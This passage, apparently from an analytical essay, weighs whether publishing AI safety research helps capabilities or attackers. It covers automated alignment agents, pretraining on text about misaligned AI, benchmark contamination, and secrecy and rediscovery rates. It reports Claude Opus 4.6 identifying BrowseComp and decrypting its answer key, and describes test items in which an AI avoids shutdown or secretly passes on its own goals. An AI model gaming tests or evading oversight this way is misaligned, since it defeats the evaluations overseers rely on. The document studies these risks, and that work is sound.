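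The new design, H3, also helped with real text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The transformer scored 20.6, and the better of the older state-space models scored 24.0. H3 scored 21.0, closing 3.0 points of that 3.4-point gap.

Interpretability research provided the induction-head test and a reason to think both tests mattered. The other test, associative recall, came from a 2016 paper on a different subject and might have led the team to a similar design on its own. But the older models did fairly well on associative recall, whereas Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance on the induction-head test, which made the weakness much easier to see.

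The design inspired by induction heads contributed less to the team's headline results. Their larger models were hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers. A small H3 hybrid scored 19.6 (lower is better), which beat the transformer, but a hybrid built from Gated State Spaces scored 19.8. The design therefore improved a model that already had some attention by only 0.2 points. FlashConv, the team's faster way of running these models on graphics processors, was engineered separately.

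According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), models that retain information selectively, depending on the input, replaced H3's fixed construction a year later. FlashConv remained influential for longer, because the software that runs these newer models was developed directly from it.

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. One commenter replied that none of the advances credited to interpretability was known to have improved the best models. He added that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect, so past failures are only weak reassurance. Another commenter objected that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment, and that far more papers used it for capabilities than for alignment. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research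 at Anthropic, wrote that the company considers each release individually and has a formal review for difficult ones.

### Agents that look for safety methods

RLHF and H3 both took skilled people months or years to develop. Agents can now search for training methods much faster. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), mentioned earlier for its results on deception, covered ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking. A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure.

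Four other agents began by writing a survey of published methods. Each of the five then proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and read the others' results before trying again. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result that the method closed. It was averaged over several benchmarks in a way that gave zero if performance on any of them failed to improve.

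The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after up to eight hours of work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is not direct, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives a comparison that favors the agents even more, in which agents closed 85% of the gap in deception and people closed 20%. It appears to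 compare the average human idea with the agents' best.

It is unclear whether the new methods also improve capabilities. The study rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but this rule would not have excluded a method that raised them. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success by the strong model's performance, so the same score measured both the safety result and the capability result.

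A safety method can also speed up AI development by removing a reason to delay a release. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. The test covered only the ten failures, so Anthropic couldn't have skipped its usual training. But if such methods become good enough to replace months of work, companies could release each model sooner. Habryka thought RLHF had a similar effect by making chatbots ready to sell.

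### What the agents took from published papers

The agents relied heavily on existing research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with a simpler method related to RLHF. Against jailbreaks, the agents used an interpretability technique that edits the part of a model responsible for refusing requests. Their safety methods therefore drew on both RLHF and interpretability research, which people criticize for helping capabilities.

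Chen and colleagues tested the value of the literature by removing the survey from a run on sycophancy. The share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had one run, so the drop is only suggestive. In a similar test of the forum where agents shared results, the complete system scored 23.3%, about six points below the 29.4%. Chance or small differences in set-up could therefore explain much of the nine-point drop.

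A single extra idea added much less. Agents did about equally well in the 30 runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas and the 30 in which they chose their own direction. This suggests that one more untested proposal helps an agent little once it has read the field's research, though a published method with experimental results may help more.

### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems where no program could score each attempt. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. An agent running Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model credit and access to GPUs. The original researchers then graded the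 resulting papers.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems that reviewed the work identified many of the same faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

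Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also already chosen their own approach to the question, and they knew that an AI had written the work. When the team repeated one of the tests with different software, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same faults.

This study and Chen and colleagues' both used Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain the contrast. The task probably does, because Chen and colleagues' agents could easily make many attempts and learn at once which was best. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives another reason why automation may favour capabilities. A model can't fake a high score in mathematics, but it may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. The two rejected papers also fit the earlier conclusion that agents make less difference to abstract insights than to practical methods.

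### What would isolate the papers' effect

The companies' own statements give only a loose limit on how much AI now speeds up AI research. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having saved its researchers several weeks in training a smaller model, but left this claim out of its 81-page safety report. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, the safety report for a new model, that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI.

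A speed-up below twofold could still be large. Suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, and published safety papers account for 5% of the extra progress. Both figures are invented. The papers would then add 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 years of progress each year, or about nine days. Nobody knows the second figure, and it could be close to zero. The calculation also leaves out any direct help the papers give human researchers.

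None of these studies separates the effect of published safety papers from other causes of progress. ChatGPT had a new interface and a better underlying model as well as RLHF. H3 drew on several older ideas. Chen and colleagues removed all the literature at once and measured only progress on safety.

A better experiment would give each agent one of two libraries. Both would contain the same general machine-learning papers, but one would add safety papers and the other would add unrelated papers of similar length. Half the agents with each library would try to raise a capability score, and the other half would try to raise a safety score. The difference between libraries on the capability task would help estimate K, and the difference on the safety task would help estimate D. As suggested for *Claudini*, the agents would have no internet access and would use a model older than the papers.

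The experiment would need many runs. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, when results typically vary by *s* from run to run, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16 s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. If *s* is six points and the papers add three, that is 64 runs per group, or 256 in all. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and the whole experiment would cost about $250,000 plus graphics processors. A large AI company could easily afford that.

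The results would cover only what agents gain from the papers, whereas any speed-up from RLHF came through customers, investors and rival companies. To measure that speed-up, investigators would need to know when each company adopted RLHF, whether its staff had learned it from a paper or from a former colleague, and what the company had planned to use instead.

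## What models take from safety papers in training and at run time

Safety papers, and online discussions of them, can influence a model during pretraining even if no attacker or company deliberately uses them. Much of this writing describes AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model might learn from it that AI systems behave this way, and then do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Neither M nor K in the earlier sum includes this harm, because it can happen without anyone misusing the paper or any system becoming more capable.

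### An experiment with text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The four main versions differed in what their training data included about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a keyword filter to remove most text about AI, roughly 9% of the total, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% of extra documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems in these documents misbehaved in one version and behaved well in the other.

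The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. In one question, an AI designing its successor can pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned action, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the answers.

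| Text about AI in training | Article questions, after pretraining | Textbook questions, after pretraining | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the team gave every version the same post-training, using about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The team also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

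Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect. Examples of bad behaviour raised the score on the article questions by only six points, to 51%, and did not raise it on the textbook questions. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had lost its slight preference for good behaviour but had not gained one for bad behaviour. When the team added the bad examples in a short final stage of pretraining instead of throughout, the score on the article questions reached 74%.

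Post-training reduced these differences without removing them. The gap between the models trained on ordinary and filtered text shrank from 14 points to 6, and most of the benefit from the good examples remained. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining (third row) ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. But when they added the bad examples only at the end of pretraining, the finished model scored 43%, worse than the 34% for ordinary text. Whether text about misaligned AI makes a finished model better or worse apparently depends on when it appears in training. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

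### From synthetic documents to real papers

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of real safety papers. Other AI models wrote the extra documents, about 15 million in all, some as research papers and others as news stories, lectures or film plots. The team also matched them to the test more closely than any field's real papers would be. An average article question had about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly.

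The good examples also helped with the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, so the models weren't just memorising answers. But both sets of questions cover similar risks. Fiction about kind and trustworthy AI characters helped much less. Tice and colleagues think this may be mainly because the good examples were more similar to the test, although the stories also contained less information about how an AI should act.

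Only the comparison between ordinary and filtered text uses material that people wrote, but the filter removed general discussion of AI and science fiction about evil machines along with safety research. It removed about 46 billion tokens from the main stage of pretraining. A safety paper of 15,000 tokens would be about one three-millionth of that. If each token had the same influence, one more paper would not measurably change a model's behavior.

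The 14-point gap between those two versions may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. The model trained on ordinary text was the most likely to choose an answer by its position. Averaging over both answer orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%, whatever its training text contained about AI.

A more direct test would remove only the safety papers and keep the other text about AI. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one model at about $35,000, so training five models with the papers and five without would cost around $350,000. The result might not hold for much larger models, and models this small couldn't settle whether what an AI reads matters much for the most serious risks. Some researchers doubt that it does, because a capable AI with its own goals could work out for itself that power would help it achieve them.

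### Why the team doesn't recommend a general filter

Tice and colleagues prefer adding good examples to removing bad ones, mainly because adding them worked better. Filtering lowered the score after pretraining from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples to ordinary text lowered it to 9%. Doing both lowered it to 4%, but after post-training, doing both was only about two points better than adding good examples alone. A developer that adds good examples therefore gains little from also filtering, and doesn't have to find every harmful document in a huge collection.

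Tice and colleagues also think a model needs to know what bad behaviour looks like. Many of their good examples show an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model that has never read about such a choice may not understand what is wrong with the tempting option. They point to earlier studies in which some exposure to toxic text during pretraining led to safer models in the end. Another researcher, commenting on an early draft, raised a related concern. Developers sometimes accidentally reward a model for gaming its task during later training, and a model that knows nothing about this problem might learn a worse general lesson from the reward.

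Papers on oversight are a possible exception, because a misaligned model could learn from them how people monitor it. But safety research also needs models that know the field well enough to help with it.

### Test questions in the training data

Training on published work can also spoil tests, because a model that has seen the questions and answers may score well from memory. This contamination makes tests of dangerous abilities overstate how dangerous a model is, and tests of good behaviour overstate how safe it is. Overstating safety is usually the worse mistake.

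Researchers can reduce contamination by putting a canary string, which is a long, unique code, in each file. Developers can then search for the code when they assemble training data and discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code anyway, its developer probably trained it on at least one such document. Canary strings work only if developers look for them, and they fail when somebody copies a question without the code, for instance into a blog post about the benchmark.

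A canary string couldn't have fully protected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that companies used for about 18 months to compare their models. In each problem, a model gets a bug report from an open-source project and has to repair the code. The original repairs were public before the benchmark existed, and many developers train their models on code from those projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. If no model could solve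 any of the faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some of them. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so the total effect on the scores is unknown.

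The audit doesn't show how much of this contamination came from publishing the benchmark. On one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced a feature that the tests required, but it could have learned this from the project's own release notes. Safety researchers who write entirely new questions have more control over contamination, because there are no older copies for an AI developer to collect.

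OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" after Epoch's own review. OpenAI also wants experts to write more tests privately, though outsiders would struggle to find faults like these in private tests.

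### Models that find the answers during a test

An agent with web access can come across a test's answers while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides this problem into three levels. At the mildest level, a search result's address reveals the benchmark's name or the question's number. At the next, the agent finds material that makes the question much easier to answer. At the most serious level, it finds a page with both the question and the answer, and only has to copy the answer.

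The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 went looking for the answers to BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. The encrypted answers and the means of decrypting them were both public. On two questions, after a long and unsuccessful search, the model suspected that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. It tried the same approach on 16 others but failed for technical reasons. Anthropic believes this is the first documented case of a model identifying a benchmark and decrypting its answers without knowing beforehand which benchmark it was taking.

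The effect on the model's score was tiny. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 corrects for 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways when several agents worked together, presumably including the two decrypted answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Anthropic doesn't regard this as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. The company is more concerned about how far a model might go to finish a difficult task. A model that recognizes a safety test can spoil it, as Lermen warned, even if it never finds an answer key. The Decoder mentions an earlier study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually tell tests from real tasks, with a hit rate of 0.95 when it worked as an agent.

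Keeping test questions private solves only part of this problem. Opus 4.6 couldn't have decrypted an answer key that nobody had posted, but it became suspicious because the question was oddly specific, and a private question can be just as odd.

Princeton publishes encrypted transcripts with instructions for opening them, and the case also shows a weakness in this practice, since a capable agent can follow the instructions. A login is a stronger barrier. Anthropic says its web crawler doesn't open password-protected pages, and login requirements were among the obstacles that stopped Opus 4.6 on some other questions.

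### Filtering knowledge that an agent can look up

Some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models altogether. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological threats, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, 8–9% of the total. In the last stage of pretraining, a milder version used a small language model to identify and keep some of the harmless flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

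O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and they did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model might do. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. This is the best evidence that leaving documents out of pretraining can have a lasting effect on a model's knowledge.

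But the filtered models could still use the knowledge if someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a question about each. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. No combination of safeguards worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

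A developer could use the same kind of filter to remove papers about attacks on AI systems. The model would then contain less information about those attacks, but an agent with a browser could still look up the papers. Opus 4.6 found a published attack method online during the *Claudini* experiments. Filtering is more useful against someone who runs a model without web access and doesn't know which papers to give it.

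O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use that tool directly, so the model adds little. This is a good argument when the person only wants a fact, but a weaker one when the paper describes a method that takes skill, because an agent can also supply the skill. The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* did this when they turned papers into working code. The questions about the abstracts were meant to be easy for any non-expert who had the text, so they tested reading more than skill. A larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what the filter left in.

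For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining filtering with gated access. A company would filter sensitive papers out of the model's pretraining data, then connect the model to a database of those papers only for trusted users. Untrusted users would get a model that had not been trained on the papers and could not look them up in the database. This would protect very little if the same papers were on the open web and the model had a browser.

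## Whether withholding keeps knowledge from attackers and competitors

Withholding a result lowers M or K only while other people don't have it. They may discover it themselves, another group that knows it may publish it, or someone may steal it. The sooner any of these happens, the less protection a team gets in return for the drawbacks of secrecy.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The best figures on rediscovery come from software security, where two 2017 studies reached very different results. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the records of four software projects for serious flaws that two separate parties had reported. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report.

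| Software | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android operating system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The true rediscovery rates are probably higher. Once a patch is out, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, and attackers have no reason to report it at all. Records are also incomplete. In 2014, two groups independently found Heartbleed within days of each other, after the flaw had been in OpenSSL for years, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one of them.

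The think tank RAND found a much lower rate in a study of 207 zero-day flaws that a private group had collected over 14 years. Other people found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws within a year, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the figure for the first ninety days at under 1%. In the other study, the rate after three months was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

The two studies sampled different flaws. Herr and colleagues included any reported serious flaw, and some of those might be useless in a real attack. RAND's collection resembled what an intelligence agency might keep, and flaws chosen for that purpose may be harder to find. RAND's sample was also small, with reliable dates for only about 127 flaws.

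The studies also counted different events. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines RAND's "collision rate" as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. According to The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that critics worry mostly about criminals and foreign governments that find a flaw and keep quiet. RAND's measure excludes these undisclosed discoveries.

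Neither rate applies directly to AI. But RAND's rate was only 40% over the full 14 years, which suggests that a jailbreak that takes unusual expertise to find could stay secret for years, as a difficult software flaw can.

### Whether AI raises the rate

Several open-source maintainers say duplicate reports have become common now that people use language models to search for security flaws. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using these models were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once.

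These reports fit the idea that people who ask similar models similar questions get similar answers. In *Claudini*, two different models also arrived at the same combination of techniques, though both had started from the same library.

A third is well above 12.7%, but the comparison doesn't show how much AI has changed the rate. Bagnall gave a rough impression and no earlier figure for Samba. Less serious flaws also have higher duplicate rates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues in 2017 that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most serious flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. If Samba's bugs were mostly at that lower level, a third would be only a modest increase.

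In the earlier embargo example, secrecy was the better choice as long as an attacker's daily chance of finding the flaw stayed below about 2.7%. Android's rate over the first month works out at roughly 0.5% a day. If a third of flaws have a second finder within 90 days, the daily chance is about 0.45%. It reaches 2.7% if a third have a second finder within 15 days. The calculation treats every second finder as an attacker and leaves out attackers who never report what they find.

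One participant in the maintainers' discussion wanted to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public and refuse to embargo it. Bagnall cautioned that models also make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so he saw a case for coordinating the fixes even if nobody coordinates the disclosure. A second researcher reporting the same flaw doesn't mean that criminals are using it. VulnCheck found known attacks on 1.3% of the flaws discovered with AI, which CyberScoop reports is about the same as the rate for all flaws.

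### One publisher is enough

Even if rediscovery is slow, several groups may already know a result, and any one of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this can go wrong even when everyone means well.

Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this for certain. Each of *N* groups makes its own estimate, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that publication would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

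$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of publishing something that should be withheld, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It would be 23% with five groups and 92% with 50. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of the 20 groups would have to make this mistake only about once in 390 decisions. The group that publishes is the one with the most optimistic estimate of the effects of publishing, so a large field can publish too much even if its members are unbiased on average.

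Independence is a strong assumption, because AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and may ask the same few models for advice, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all 20 groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 5%. A realistic figure is between 5% and 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each group be more cautious than its own estimate suggests. In one version of their model, the true value of publishing and the errors in the groups' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A group acting alone should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 if two groups could publish, and to 1 if four could.

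The groups could also vote. If all 20 followed the majority, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall below one in a billion, again assuming independent errors. But they would need to know about each other and know enough about the secret to judge it. If sharing that much is too dangerous, each group can try to predict how the others would vote. American biologists made something like a collective decision in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference the next February agreed on safety guidelines.

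The principle's proponents admit it isn't at all clear that universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue for the opposite conclusion.

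Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so a tendency to act alone helped correct for that. Scientists now win prizes for being first, and may need the opposite correction. In AI, whether to hold back probably depends on who has the result. A university team with a new attack has a career incentive to publish, so the advice to hold back suits it. An employee who knows about a safety problem that the company would prefer to hide is closer to Ellsberg's position.

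### Leaks from restricted collections

Someone can still steal or pass on copies of research after access is restricted. Herr and colleagues point to the Shadow Brokers, a group that released hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. One of those tools made the WannaCry computer worm possible. Few AI safety teams could protect an archive better than the agency, which specialises in keeping secrets.

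A theft can also release an entire collection at once, whereas rediscovery usually exposes one item at a time. The agents in *Claudini* did much better with a library of 33 attack methods than with a single method, so a private archive of tested attacks could do more harm if it leaked than its papers would have done individually.

Withheld information about AI has also leaked. But the leaks about the White House's testing framework and Google DeepMind's embargo exposed rules and policies, so they are poor evidence of how often restricted test questions or attack code leak.

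The risk of a leak also grows with time. In the earlier example of a gated test set, 25 approved groups, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, had a combined chance of about 22%. If that is the risk for one year, it rises to 53% over three. A team can limit the risk by ending access and asking the groups to delete their copies once the work is finished, though it can't check that everyone complies.

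### How long a secret lasts

A rough estimate of how long a secret will last has to combine these risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year a secret has a 10% chance of rediscovery, a 5% chance that someone who knows it publishes, and a 5% chance of leaking. If the risks are independent, the secret has an 81% chance of surviving each year (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) and an even chance of lasting a little over three years. If AI raised the chance of rediscovery to 30%, the time it has an even chance of lasting would fall to about a year and a half.

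People often use the delay between closed and open-weight models as a guide to how long withholding protects knowledge about building powerful models. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that this delay had averaged four months since January. It combined many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. Requiring the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score raised the estimate to six months.

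The true delay may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

None of these figures measures how long secrets last, because companies that fall behind often lack computing power as well as knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies need computing power for the experiments that show which ideas work, as well as for the final training run. A company that learned every secret on the day a rival released a model would still have to train its own. If training takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, that company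 would be about three months behind even with no secrecy.

The gap can also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. In a practice often called distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can copy some of the stronger model's abilities this way without learning how its makers produced them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing needed several-fold.

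Cases where outsiders reconstructed a particular method are more informative. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built similar models within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough encourages imitators by proving that the goal is possible, as Bostrom also argued about demonstrations. Gossip and researchers who change jobs also spread the details.

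These were famous successes that many people wanted to copy. A minor training trick unknown to outsiders could stay secret much longer. But withholding the method behind an impressive public result is more likely to delay others by months than by years.

### When a delay of months is worth having

Delaying publication by a few months is useful if other organisations can finish preparing a defence in that time. If nobody is preparing one, the benefit depends on whether the harm will end on a fixed date. If an attack works only on models that a company will retire next June, publishing four months later prevents four months of misuse. But if attackers would get two years of use out of the method whenever it appeared, the delay only postpones the harm.

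Open-weight agents lag behind the strongest hosted ones, which can give defenders time even after publication. Suppose only the strongest hosted agents can turn a certain paper into a working attack. For the first four to six months, an attacker has to use an agent whose owner can monitor and refuse requests. After that, an open-weight agent may be able to do the work. A team that waits six months before telling anyone loses the period when defenders could have had the paper while attackers still faced those controls. The team can avoid that loss by privately notifying the right defenders, if it knows who they are.

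The value of delaying a competitor depends on what safety researchers do with the extra time. Withholding one training method also gains much less than four months, because that figure reflects everything the leading companies know and own. Publishing a method can help those companies at least as much as the ones trying to catch up. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies still follow the academic literature, and that some methods save more computing power in larger training runs, which the richest companies can best afford.

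### What secrecy costs

Withholding data makes results harder to check, as the two rediscovery studies show. The first version of *Taking Stock* gave rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox that were about three percentage points higher than the corrected ones. After feedback from other researchers, Herr and colleagues rechecked the records and found that some of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice. They corrected the figures and published the data and the code used to process it. RAND published little more than summary statistics, so outsiders can't check its 5.8% figure for similar mistakes. Readers must likewise take an AI company's safety score on trust if the company doesn't publish the test.

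Secrecy also shuts out researchers who would have studied the material. Herr and colleagues talked to more than a dozen companies and open-source projects. Google gave them access to Android's records, but Apple, Microsoft and Cisco didn't provide theirs, so the study covers only open-source software and doesn't show whether vulnerabilities are rediscovered as often in Windows.

Some AI companies have also become more restrictive, as with the reported DeepMind embargo. Access to models has changed in both directions. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, while Baidu had abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with an open one. Outsiders can study a model's internal workings only if they can obtain its parameters, so these decisions affect much of interpretability research.

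The amount of repeated work is harder to measure. For each duplicate report, at least two parties spent time finding the same flaw. This repetition has some value, because a duplicate shows the maker that the flaw is easy to find and needs an urgent patch. In AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments probably repeat what larger companies already know, but outsiders can't tell how many.

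### Secrecy by law

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is legally secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it stays secret until officials decide to release it.

In 1979 *The Progressive* prepared an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had put together from unclassified sources. The US government sued to stop it but dropped the case before the courts settled whether the law it relied on was constitutional, and the magazine published the article. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. Several governments had kept the mechanism secret, but the magazine's staff believed the secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite and was fuelling the Cold War.

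The law probably helped keep the mechanism out of print until then. It also left early nuclear scientists unsure what they could publish or even discuss, and critics warned that officials could use it to hide accidents and contamination.

A milder system for cryptography didn't last as long. From around 1980, researchers could voluntarily send papers to the National Security Agency for review before publication. The arrangement broke down after about a decade, as businesses found more uses for encryption and the field grew. AI research resembles cryptography more than bomb design, because companies and universities around the world do it on commercially available computers. Governments can guard the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb-maker needs even with the plans in hand, but an attacker with a jailbreak paper may need only a laptop and an agent.
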